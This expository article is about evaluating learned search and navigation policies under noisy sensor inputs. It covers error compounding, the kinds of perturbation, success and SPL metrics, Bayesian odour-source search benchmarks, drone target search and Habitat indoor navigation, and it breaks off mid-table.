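# Testing learned search and planning policies with noisy inputs

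## What noisy inputs do to a policy that acts

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. For example, a thermostat might switch on the heating when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. A learned policy gets its rule from training, and today it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, adjusting it towards actions that earned more reward. Imitation learning trains it to copy recorded demonstrations, such as a person steering a robot by remote control.

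Learned search and planning policies do three different jobs. Learned search means finding a target whose position the policy is not given, as when a household robot looks for a set of keys. Learned route planning means getting to a known place, as when a delivery robot heads for an address. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for mobile robots. Its "ObjectGoal" task names a category, such as keys or a refrigerator, while its "PointGoal" task gives coordinates. Learned tree search means looking through possible sequences of moves and replies before acting, as a Go or chess program on a phone does, with a network guiding the search towards the branches worth examining.

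A planner works out a sequence of future actions before taking the next one. Many learned navigation policies have no planner and choose an action, such as "turn left", directly from the latest camera image.

### State and observation

The state is how the world actually is at a given moment, including where the robot stands, where the walls are and how fast a trolley is rolling. The observation is what the sensors report to the policy. The link between them is usually written $p(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ when the state is $s$. If a wall is 2.00 m away and a depth sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, then $p(o \mid s)$ is a bell curve centred on 2.00 m, and about a third of the readings are wrong by more than 10 cm. Observation noise is error of this kind, and it does not itself change the state.

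The standard model of acting on such readings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, the observation model $p(o \mid s)$ and a reward. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, formulated one for a robot that pushes a box across a table to a target position and angle. The observation holds the box's position and angle and the position of the pusher. The friction forces and the box's velocity are part of the state but not the observation, so the policy would lack information even with a perfect camera. To compensate, they tried either giving the network its ten latest observations at once or giving it a memory. A more formal remedy is to keep a belief,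 a probability distribution over the possible states that is updated with each new observation, as the odour-seeking agents in the next section do.

One complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit, is an episode. The return is the total reward that the policy collects in it:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many researchers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In the box task, the policy gets a reward of 50 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for running out of time or leaving the workspace. Small rewards along the way encourage it to get closer to the target. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

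### Why errors cost more in a loop

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes affect what it observes next, so one error caused by a noisy input can lead to others. For example, if a robot's sensor places a doorway 20 cm too far to the left, the robot turns left and faces the door frame. It may never have seen the frame from that angle in training, so its next action is less reliable.

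*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how mistakes can accumulate when a policy acts. If an imitation policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations its demonstrator visited, its expected number of mistakes over an episode of $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that number can be as high as 10, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes when labelling 100 unrelated images.

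Some tasks reach that worst case, but in many others an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. In those tasks, the error can grow as roughly $T\epsilon$, provided that the policy has trained on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, supplies this training. The policy acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reached, and the policy retrains on the data with those answers added. DAgger is still a standard remedy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same chain of small errors, unfamiliar observations and further errors, and uses a variant of DAgger in its experiments. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow even faster, exponentially with the number of steps.

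None of this needs a noisy sensor. Noise just adds a steady supply of first mistakes.

But feedback also lets a policy correct errors, so ignoring a noisy sensor is not a general solution. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to join two objects it was already holding, such as a bottle and its cap, using position estimates from one camera. The policy completed the assembly in 48 of 60 trials across three tasks. When they replayed action sequences that had worked in simulation and ignored the sensors, the hand completed only 2.

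A test that only feeds a policy noisy copies of recorded observations and counts how often its output changes will miss both effects. Detecting them requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next.

### The kinds of input error

A perturbation is any change a tester makes to the observation, and its severity is its size on whatever scale the test defines. The most common kind is independent random noise, where the tester adds a new random number to each reading at each step, usually drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, offers both distributions as defaults. A constant offset is an error that stays the same throughout an episode, such as the error produced by a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle.

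Real sensors tend to have both. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues wrote the observed position of their box as

$$o_t = x_t + \delta_{\text{episode}} + \delta_{\text{step}}$$

where $x_t$ is the true position, the simulator draws $\delta_{\text{episode}}$ once at the start, and it draws $\delta_{\text{step}}$ again at every step. Both had a standard deviation of 1 mm. (The names vary between papers. They call the per-episode term "correlated noise", and others call it a bias.)

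The two terms behave very differently once a policy can combine several readings. Suppose a robot stands still and takes 25 depth readings of a wall, each with an independent error of standard deviation $s = 10$ cm. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of $n$ errors has variance $ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $s^2/n$. The standard deviation of the mean is then

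$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10\ \text{cm}}{\sqrt{25}} = 2\ \text{cm}.$$

If every reading is 10 cm too long, the mean of 25 readings is also 10 cm too long, and so is the mean of 25,000. With both errors present, the typical (root-mean-square) error of one reading is about 14 cm, and averaging 25 readings reduces it only to 10.2 cm.

A constant offset can also be impossible to detect from the input. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, describes this problem for a robot arm reaching for an object. Until the gripper touches the object, readings shifted by 10 mm are identical to those the policy would receive if the object were actually in the shifted position. A policy that tracks objects well will therefore track the false position just as well. Pei and colleagues compared random noise with constant offsets. Performance stayed above 60% under random noise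 with a standard deviation of 3 cm, three times the level used in training. When they added a large enough constant offset to the noise, the policy did worse on one task, joining the parts of a syringe, than a version that had no information about the objects.

Correlated noise, whose successive errors resemble one another, falls in between, and the next section shows how it harms a searching agent's performance. Testers usually generate it with a rule called AR(1), in which each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random part. Malili set the correlation between successive errors at 0.78, so that an error faded over about 0.2 seconds. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses AR(1) noise, at six levels, but adds it to recordings after the policy has finished acting. This suits the paper's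 purpose of detecting such noise, but doesn't show how well a policy would have acted on the noisy inputs.

Readings can also go missing. The test suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) can set a reading to zero for a while or leave it stuck at an old value. A stuck value is probably worse for a policy without memory, because each reading looks plausible on its own.

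When observations are delayed, the policy receives a correct reading of a past state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from action delay, where the policy's actions take effect late. The error from an observation delay depends on speed. A delay of 100 milliseconds causes no error in the position of a parked car, but an error of 1.4 metres if the car is moving at 50 km/h.

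Testers use image corruption, such as blur, glare or dead pixels, to imitate a camera fault or poor viewing conditions. *NavTrust* (2026), for example, corrupts the colour images, depth maps and written instructions given to seven indoor navigation systems.

The remaining kind, a worst-case perturbation, involves no chance. It is the change, within a stated limit, that lowers the policy's return the most (a later section gives the formal model). In practice, testers search for an approximation to it. Random errors in many readings partly cancel, but an adversary can push all the readings in the harmful direction and so do much more damage within the same limit. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compares both kinds at the same limits, and the adversarial perturbations are generally stronger.

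### Noise in the actions and in the world

A drone with a faulty position sensor is still where it was. A drone in a gust of wind has moved. Test reports often file both under "noise", so it helps to have a clear way of separating them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into a product of factors:

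$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

From left to right, these are the state, the observation, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. Every perturbation described above changes how the policy's observation is produced, but not the physics or the reward rule. For delay, $p(o \mid s)$ has to be extended slightly so that the observation can depend on earlier states. Wind, friction and a heavier load change $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Noise in the actions, such as a motor overshooting its command, acts like a change in that factor too, because the next state depends on the action carried out rather than the one the policy chose.

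Observation noise and action noise are hard to compare. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), a simulated robot navigates by 64 laser distance readings, and action noise does more damage than sensor noise "at matched levels". The order is reversed for simulated walking and running in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where even mild observation noise does serious harm and action noise matters only at higher magnitudes. The results may differ mostly because of the units. In the laser test, the sensor noise is a standard deviation and the action noise is the probability of swapping the chosen action for a random one, so there is no obvious way to equate 5% of one with 5% of the other. According to the walking study, its two noise scales are not directly comparable either.

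### Success, SPL and retention

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the policy reaches its goal. For navigation, Anderson and colleagues insisted that an episode should count as a success only if the robot is near the goal when it takes a special "DONE" action to signal that it has finished, so merely passing the goal does not count.

Conventions differ a lot on how near to the goal a robot must stop to succeed. Anderson and colleagues recommended twice the robot's width, which came to 0.4 m in their standard scenarios. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for robots that follow written directions. A robot that always stops one metre short because of a sensor offset would fail every episode at 0.4 m but pass every one at 3 m.

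The success rate ignores detours. SPL, success weighted by path length, counts them:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = S_i \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{d_i}{q_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of episodes and $c_i$ is the contribution of episode $i$. $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $q_i$ is the length of the robot's path. A robot has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. If noise makes a robot walk 16 m to a goal when the shortest path is 10 m, its success rate stays the same but that episode's contribution falls to 0.625.

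*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists some known faults of SPL. Scores vary a great deal from sample to sample, they cannot be compared across datasets with different path lengths, and SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. The last fault matters especially for noise tests, because a robot can spend time stopping and looking around to collect more readings without lowering its SPL.

The clean score is a policy's performance with unperturbed observations, on whatever measure is used, and retention is its score under noise divided by the clean score. A policy that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 has a retention of 0.75. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a policy that takes camera pictures and a written instruction and fits a battery into a computer mouse. At the highest severity tested, the policy retained 0.95 of its clean performance under altered gravity but only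 0.33 under image blur. By the paper's measure, that blur changed the images by only 13%. A brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much but barely lowered performance, so the amount of pixel change is a poor predictor of how much performance falls.

Retention can also mislead. A policy that drops from 0.40 to 0.38 retains 0.95 of its score, but it is still worse than one that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 and retains only 0.75. The ratio also makes no sense for negative returns, which are common. In one pushing task of Chen and colleagues, a random policy collects about −146 and a trained one about −24. A later section covers whether the clean score is the right denominator.

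### Noise at test time and noise in training

A tester can train a policy on clean observations and add noise only afterwards, which measures how the finished policy copes with noise it never encountered in training. The tester can also include noise throughout training, which measures whether the learning procedure can produce a good policy from noisy readings. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the second approach on the grounds that real systems have no separate, cleaner environment to train in.

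Roboticists routinely train policies with noise to prepare them for noisy inputs. Del Aguila Ferrandis et al. and Pei et al. both trained in simulation with noisy positions and then ran their policies on real hardware. But training with noise can also make a policy worse. The walking and running experiments in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* support an earlier finding that even low observation noise during training does far more damage than the same noise at test time, apparently because it disrupts learning.

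Malili found a specific mechanism in imitation learning. People who demonstrate a task steer the arm towards the object, so the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is. A network that trains on noisy object readings learns to lean on this clue, and gives the reading a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the reading noise and $V$ the variance of the error in the clue. For one type of network, a diffusion policy, on a task of picking up a can, Malili measured $V$ at 12 mm of noise and predicted a weight of 0.082 at 24 mm. The measured weight was 0.087. Such a policy all but ignores the object sensor, which looks like excellent robustness on recorded data.

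In a closed loop, the arm's position becomes an unreliable clue because it now results from the policy's own earlier actions. With perfect readings, success on the can task was 1.00 for the policy trained without noise, and 0.88, 0.65 and 0.22 for those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. Even under 12 mm of random noise, no diffusion setup trained with noise beat the clean-trained policy on average. A simpler type of network did benefit from training with noise, gaining 17 to 30 percentage points on a task of fitting a nut onto a peg. These results all come from simulation, with two training runs per setting, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

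### A basic test

The simplest sound test adds noise only after training, and it goes like this.

1. Freeze the policy, so that it cannot learn from the noise during the test.
2. Choose the perturbation and write it down in full: which readings it affects, what distribution the errors come from, whether they change every step or once per episode, and the random seed.
3. Sweep the severity from zero upwards, ideally past the level that the real sensor produces.
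4. Repeat over several training runs with different random seeds, and over many episodes for each.
5. Report the whole curve of score against severity, with its spread.

Chen and colleagues follow this pattern with four severity levels, labelled Q1 to Q4, five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. They pair the episodes by giving every policy the same random seeds, so no policy does well merely by drawing easier starting positions. For the battery task, they also used logs from the real robot to mark where its own errors fall on the scale. For example, its delay of 83 milliseconds in carrying out actions sits at Q2. Without such marks, a reader cannot tell whether the most severe errors on the scale are physically possible.

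Repeats matter because success rates from few episodes are imprecise. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 episodes and still 5 with 100. The real uncertainty is larger, since episodes from the same training run are all affected by the particulars of that run. Plotting success rate against noise severity matters because the ranking of policies can change. A policy that leads on clean observations may trail at high severity, and a test at a single noise level would miss this.

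## Searching for the source of a smell

A basic noise test measures how much performance a policy loses, but not how much of that loss a better policy could have avoided. Researchers can estimate both in one well-studied task, finding the source of a smell. Moths do this when they track a mate from up to about 100 metres away. A robot that could trace smells to their source would help locate gas leaks, land mines and explosives.

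Turbulence makes the source of a smell hard to find because it breaks the odour plume into patches separated by clean air. Tens of metres from the source, a searcher can go tens of seconds without detecting the odour, as Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues note in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022). Simply moving towards the stronger smell fails because the searcher cannot tell quickly enough which direction that is.

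The standard version of the problem puts an agent and an unseen source on a grid. At each step the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west and then sniffs. The episode ends when it enters the source's cell. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of steps, and the best policy finds the source in the fewest steps on average. The agent always knows its position and moves exactly as intended, so the smell is its only noisy input.

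A sniff detects some number of odour particles, or "hits", usually zero. In the model that Loisy and Heinonen (2023) use in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, this number is random, and its average falls steeply with distance from the source. On their smallest grid, the formula gives a 46% chance of at least one hit at one cell from the source, 5% at three cells and 0.5% at five. Without wind, a hit provides information about the source's distance but not its direction.

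This noise differs from a depth sensor's, which adds an error to a correct distance. A sniff that detects nothing is correct but uninformative. The observation model $p(o \mid s)$ covers both kinds of noise.

### Updating the belief

The agent keeps a belief, which here is a map giving each cell's probability of containing the source. After each sniff it updates the map with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{p(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(o \mid s')\, b(s')}$$

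The numerator multiplies the old probability of a location by the chance of getting this reading if the source were there. The denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the agent has narrowed the source down to three cells, at distances of one, three and five, and considers them equally likely. The next sniff changes its belief as follows.

| Distance to the cell | Belief before | Chance of a hit if the source is there | Belief after a hit | Belief after no hit |
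|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 46% | 89% | 22% |
| 3 | 33% | 5% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.5% | 1% | 40% |

The equal starting probabilities cancel, so after a hit, the probability that the source is in the nearest cell is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.05 + 0.005) = 0.89. One hit is therefore nearly enough to locate the source, but an empty sniff barely changes the probabilities, so the agent needs many empty sniffs to rule out a region.

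The belief contains all the information in the agent's past readings about where the source is, so a policy can choose its action from the current belief alone.

### The best move for a given belief

Let $v^*(b)$ be the highest expected return from belief $b$, which is minus the expected number of steps still to go under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v^*(b) = -1 + \max_a \sum_{b'} \Pr(b' \mid b, a)\, v^*(b')$$

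The −1 is the penalty for the next step. The sum runs over the beliefs $b'$ that the agent could hold after action $a$, one for each possible reading, weighted by their probabilities. The value is 0 once the agent finds the source.

Suppose the agent is sure that the source is either one cell to its left or one cell to its right, with equal probability. If it goes left, half the time the search is over. Otherwise the source must be on the right, now two cells away. The value is

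$$-1 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -2,$$

so the agent should expect to need two steps.

Nobody can solve this equation exactly on a realistic grid. A belief on the larger grids in the 2023 benchmark is a list of 11,025 or 13,041 probabilities, and the equation has to hold for every possible list. Practical methods either approximate $v^*$ or replace it with a simpler goal.

**A neural value function.** Loisy and Heinonen trained a network to estimate $v^*$ from the belief. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. At first the network's weights are random and so are the agent's moves. As the estimates improve, the agent reaches beliefs more like those a good policy would reach, and the network trains on them. To act, the agent works out the possible next beliefs for each of the four moves and picks the move with the best average estimate.

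**Point-based solvers.** These solve the equation only at a sample of beliefs. They store a collection of vectors, each with one number per state, and estimate the value of a belief as

$$v(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_s b(s)\, \alpha(s).$$

Each vector $\alpha$ has an action attached, and the agent takes the action of the vector with the highest total. Perseus gathers its sample of beliefs before it starts solving. For the odour problem, it needed a good existing rule to gather the beliefs and an extra reward for getting closer to the source. The form of this reward does not change which policy is best. SARSOP builds a tree of beliefs reachable from the starting belief and cuts off branches that begin with provably bad actions. It also computes upper and lower bounds on the best possible value, which get closer together as it runs.

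**Infotaxis.** Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed this rule in 2007. It makes no attempt to solve the Bellman equation. The agent picks the move that it expects to leave it least uncertain about the source's location, with uncertainty measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_s b(s) \log_2 b(s)$$

In the three-cell example, the entropy is 1.58 bits before the sniff, 0.54 after a hit and 1.54 after no hit. A hit has a probability of about 17%, so the expected entropy after the sniff is 1.37 bits. An infotactic agent does this calculation for all four moves and takes the one with the lowest expected entropy.

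An agent using infotaxis has no incentive to walk to the source once it has removed all its uncertainty, as Celani and Panizon (2024) point out in a review of search strategies. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, also found settings in which the agent sometimes enters an endless loop. A variant called space-aware infotaxis adds the expected distance to the source to the quantity the agent tries to reduce.

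### The 2023 benchmark

Loisy and Heinonen compared these methods on four problems. The search times below belong to the best policy they obtained for each one.

| Problem | Grid | Mean steps to the source | Steps by which 99% of searches succeed | Mean hits per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind, small | 19 × 19 | 13.2 | 79 | 1.7 |
| No wind, large | 53 × 53 | 34 | 152 | 10 |
| Wind, occasional hits | 81 × 41 | 63 | 274 | 6 |
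| Wind, almost no hits | 81 × 41 | 217 | 1,331 | 1.6 |

Good searches looked alike whatever method produced them. The agent first made long straight moves, spiralling outwards if there was no wind and surging upwind if there was. When it detected the smell, its belief about the source's location narrowed to a small area, which the agent then searched thoroughly.

The neural policy had the shortest mean search time on the first three problems, ahead of Perseus and SARSOP. All three policies almost always found the source. Space-aware infotaxis, which needs no training, came very close to them on those problems.

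On the fourth problem, the neural policy did worse than plain infotaxis and both solvers. An agent in this problem can expect to smell nothing for hundreds of steps, so it must in effect plan one very long route. Loisy and Heinonen suspect their training method caused the poor result, though they did not test this. The method explored by occasionally taking a random action, which is a poor way to discover a plan that succeeds only after hundreds of steps.

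Training the neural policy could take several days, whereas SARSOP needed a couple of hours. This comparison is rough because the programs ran on different machines and were written in different languages. Once trained, the network chose its moves about ten times faster than the SARSOP policy and was much smaller. For the windy problem with occasional hits, the network has 15.5 million parameters (about 62 megabytes at four bytes each) and the SARSOP policy has 121.5 million (about 486 megabytes). When Loisy and Heinonen limited SARSOP to roughly the network's size, its policies were usually worse than the neural ones. For a small robot with a modest processor, the network's speed and small size matter more than the days of training.

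### What a known noise model makes possible

This task is unusual because the agent has the exact formula that generates its readings, which no one has for camera glare or a dirty lens. The solvers can use the formula to approximate the best performance any policy could achieve from the same noisy readings. A later section covers the general use of such a same-information reference.

The choice of reference strongly affects how well a search policy appears to perform. Heinonen and colleagues (2022) started agents 49 steps from the source on the windy grid. The near-optimal Perseus policy needed about 88 steps on average, and infotaxis needed about 125. Infotaxis therefore took 2.5 times as long as an agent that knows where the source is would take, but only 1.4 times as long as the near-optimal policy. Most of its apparent shortfall comes from the lack of information, which a better policy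 would not remove.

### When the noise model is wrong

Heinonen and colleagues then changed the airflow while the agents kept updating their beliefs with the old formula. In one test they doubled the strength of turbulent mixing and halved the wind speed, which made the air more turbulent than the agents' model assumed. In the other they did the reverse. The table gives the average number of steps beyond the 49 that the shortest path requires. QMDP is a greedy rule that moves the agent toward the source's likely location and assigns no value to gathering information.

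| Policy | Correct model | More turbulent than assumed | Less turbulent than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseus | 39 | 349 | 91 |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 44 | 179 | 80 |
| Infotaxis | 76 | 175 | 120 |
| QMDP | 98 | 1,852 | 231 |

Perseus, the best policy under the correct model, took about nine times as many extra steps in the more turbulent world, while infotaxis took 2.3 times as many. Perseus also failed to find the source within 10,000 steps in 2.6% of searches, up from 0.005%, and the averages exclude those failures. Infotaxis failed in 0.01% of searches.

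Some of the slowdown was probably unavoidable, since more turbulence makes the search harder even for an agent with the right formula. Heinonen and colleagues did not compute a near-optimal policy for the new conditions, so how much was unavoidable is unknown. But infotaxis used the same wrong formula and needed only 175 extra steps, so at least about half of Perseus's 349 extra steps were avoidable.

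A near-optimal policy takes risks that shorten the search if its belief about the source's location is accurate. If the formula used to update that belief is wrong, the belief can concentrate on the wrong place, and the policy commits to searching there. Infotaxis keeps gathering evidence, which wastes steps when the formula is right but limits the damage when it is wrong. Turbulence weaker than the policy was trained for also did far less harm than stronger turbulence, so Heinonen and colleagues suggest training for more turbulence than one expects.

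### Real turbulence and correlated hits

All the tests so far drew each hit independently. In real air, an agent that has just smelled something is probably still inside the same patch of odour and likely to smell it again. Applying Bayes' rule as above treats the second hit as independent evidence. In the three-cell example, a second hit from the same spot would raise the nearest cell's probability from 89% to 99%, even if it came from the same patch and added almost no information.

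In *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mistake. They simulated a turbulent fluid in three dimensions at five wind speeds, including zero, and tracked millions of particles released from point sources. They divided a thin slice of the fluid into about 3,250 cells, and the agent registered a hit whenever its cell held enough particles.

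The agents used the true probability of a hit at every position, measured from the simulation. Their only error was to treat successive readings as independent. The researchers could also vary how strongly the readings were correlated, from a frozen plume to fully independent hits, by changing how fast the air moved relative to the agent.

For an agent that stands still, they derived an upper bound on the time needed to locate the source as precisely as its readings allow. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one reading and the next, and it is positive, the bound grows by a factor of

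$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The same factor appears when one averages correlated readings. The mean of $n$ independent readings has variance $s^2/n$. If neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho$, errors two steps apart $\rho^2$ and so on, then each reading partly repeats those before and after it. For large $n$, the variance of the mean is larger by

$$1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + 2\rho^3 + \dots = 1 + \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

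With $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. The robot that averaged 25 depth readings to reach a precision of 2 cm would need about 75. At 0.78, the correlation in Malili's tests of a robot arm, the factor is about 8. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the error behaves like a constant offset.

The factor does not apply directly to a moving agent, because the agent passes from one patch to another. Heinonen and colleagues averaged the factor over the places their agents visited and the moves the agents made, but the resulting prediction was too pessimistic in almost every case.

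In strong wind, correlation sometimes shortened the search compared with independent hits. The plume forms a long, coherent streak in these conditions, so an agent's second hit was more likely to come near the streak's centreline, which leads to the source. The benefit vanished when the researchers kept only the correlation between successive readings, so it appears to come from the plume's large-scale shape.

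The ranking of the policies depended on the wind. With a sufficiently strong mean flow, the near-optimal SARSOP policies generally kept their lead over every version of space-aware infotaxis, even though the independence assumption was wrong. The exceptions occurred when the plume was nearly frozen relative to the agent, which made correlations very strong.

With no mean flow, space-aware infotaxis, a simpler rule, beat SARSOP at all five levels of correlation tested. Without a flow to carry the odour past the agent, the same patch lingers and the agent's belief becomes overconfident. Space-aware infotaxis had an advantage, because the researchers tuned its balance between exploring and approaching separately for each condition and reported the best setting. But at three of the five levels the best setting was plain infotaxis, so the tuning does not account for the result.

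Accounting for the correlation helped the agent only a little. SARSOP policies that took account of the previous reading typically cut the excess search time by 5–15%, and in a few cases did worse. The gain was too small for them to match space-aware infotaxis in still conditions.

The agent failed more often when it took several readings per move, because repeated hits from one patch of odor convinced it early on that the source was in the wrong place. It did best with about one reading per move. When the researchers drew the hits independently instead, extra readings kept helping until the benefit levelled off. A designer who tested only with independent noise would therefore wrongly conclude that a faster sensor is always at least as good.

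Another option is to drop the noise formula. In *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026), the agent keeps no map of the source's location. It remembers only the time since its last detection and chooses moves relative to a running estimate of the local wind. It learns directly in simulated turbulence, so its training includes the correlations. In turbulence without a mean wind, it did best when the wind estimate covered an intermediate length of time. A wrong formula can't mislead this agent, but it could still overfit to the turbulence it trained in.

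### Sources that move

When the source moves, the agent can be wrong about its velocity as well as its position. In *Olfactory pursuit* (Carbone, Piro and colleagues, 2026), an agent chases a target that moves as fast as it does on a 51-by-51 grid. The target goes straight for a while, stops, and sets off in a new direction. The agent's belief covers the target's position and velocity, and at each step the agent shifts the whole belief map forward before updating it with the new reading.

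The performance of infotaxis depended heavily on how long the target kept moving in one direction. When the target turned often, it stayed near its starting point, and infotaxis performed nearly as well as the near-optimal SARSOP policy. When the target held its course for 25 steps on average, infotaxis did no better than a random walk that ignored the smell. The agent kept reducing its uncertainty about the target but never moved to intercept it.

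The remedy was a weighted mix of two goals, reducing uncertainty and intercepting the target on its predicted path. With 90% of the weight on interception, the search took about 70% less time than infotaxis at the long persistence, and it also did better than pure interception.

In a harder version, the target moved in any direction and left a trail of odour, while the agent used a simplified model of both. The mixed rule's advantage fell to about 25% when the target turned fairly often. It shrank further when the target very rarely turned, and the performance of both rules approached that of the random walk. The agent's grid-based model of motion could not represent a perfectly straight path in an arbitrary direction, so it kept predicting turns that did not happen. The odour in these tests spread by simple diffusion, and nobody has yet shown that the mixed rule still works with the correlations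 found in real turbulence.

### Drones with unreliable detectors

A drone using a camera to look for people after a flood or an earthquake faces a similar problem. It has a map of where people are likely to be and software that reports whether each patch of ground contains someone. The software can miss a person who is there or raise a false alarm over empty ground. In the model of *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), a false alarm also takes up time, because a backup team has to search the patch before the mission can continue.

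Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of containing a person, and the detector misses 20% of people and raises false alarms over 5% of empty cells. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.95} = 0.083.$$

The cell may therefore be worth searching again later. If the detector reports a person, the probability rises to 87%, and a second positive report raises it to 99%. The 99% figure again assumes independent errors, but a rock that resembles a person from one angle will probably do so again on the next pass.

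The error rates also change with altitude and zoom. In *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV*, Rasul and Yoon (2026) therefore keep separate hit and false-alarm rates for each apparent size of the target and revise them from experience. For example, a drone might start with an estimated hit rate equivalent to 8 detections in 10 looks. If it then detects only 4 of the next 10 known targets, the estimate drops to 12 in 20, or 60%. This can partly correct a wrong noise model, provided the drone eventually learns which of its detections were right.

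Goel, Jarin Lipschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Agile Active Target Sensing with a UAV*, tested a learned policy that started with an incorrect map (its prior). They generated clusters of targets in simulation and gave the drone a map with the clusters shifted or random noise added. The drone knew how often its detector made errors. A target counted as found once the estimated probability that its cell held a target passed 95%.

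Averaged over all the test maps, the learned policy scored 90.4% on the paper's measure of search efficiency, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. A conventional planner that looked several moves ahead scored 79.8%, with a standard deviation of 19.8. A rule that covered the most likely areas first scored 81.8%. As the map became less accurate, the learned policy generally still scored higher than the others, and its results varied less.

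The policy had trained on maps corrupted in the same ways, so this is evidence of robustness only to the kinds of error it had already seen. Goel and colleagues also combined shifts and random noise into a single measure of map error, which hides a difference between the two that can be large.

Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, tested random noise and systematic bias in the map separately, although their planner is a conventional optimiser with no learning. Random noise lowered performance only gradually. Systematic bias lowered it far more, and drones that followed a biased map performed about half as well as drones with no map.

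## Indoor navigation with noisy depth and no position sensor

The odour-seeking agents always had access to their own position. Indoor robots usually lack this information because satellite positioning is imprecise inside buildings and wheels slip. Researchers have measured how much this reduces performance in the point-goal task of Habitat, a simulator that uses 3D scans of real buildings. A simulated robot starts in a building it has never seen and must reach given coordinates, such as 5 m north and 3 m west of its start. At each step it moves forward 25 cm, turns or stops. It succeeds if it stops close to the goal, usually within 36 cm (twice the robot's radius).

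### From near-perfect to near zero

In the original version of the task, a "GPS+Compass" sensor gave the robot's exact position and heading at every step, the images were clean and the robot moved exactly as commanded. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that a policy called DD-PPO reached the goal in 99.6% of episodes under these conditions. The policy was a neural network with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning on billions of simulated images. It turned each camera image and the goal's current coordinates directly into an action, without a map or a planner.

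The 2020 Habitat Challenge, a yearly competition, introduced a "realistic" version that changed several things at once.

| | Original version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor | Exact at every step | None |
| Movement | Exactly as commanded | Errors measured on a real robot |
| Colour image | Clean | Gaussian noise |
| Depth image | Clean | Redwood noise model, which imitates a consumer depth camera |
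| Hitting a wall | Robot slides along it | Robot stops |

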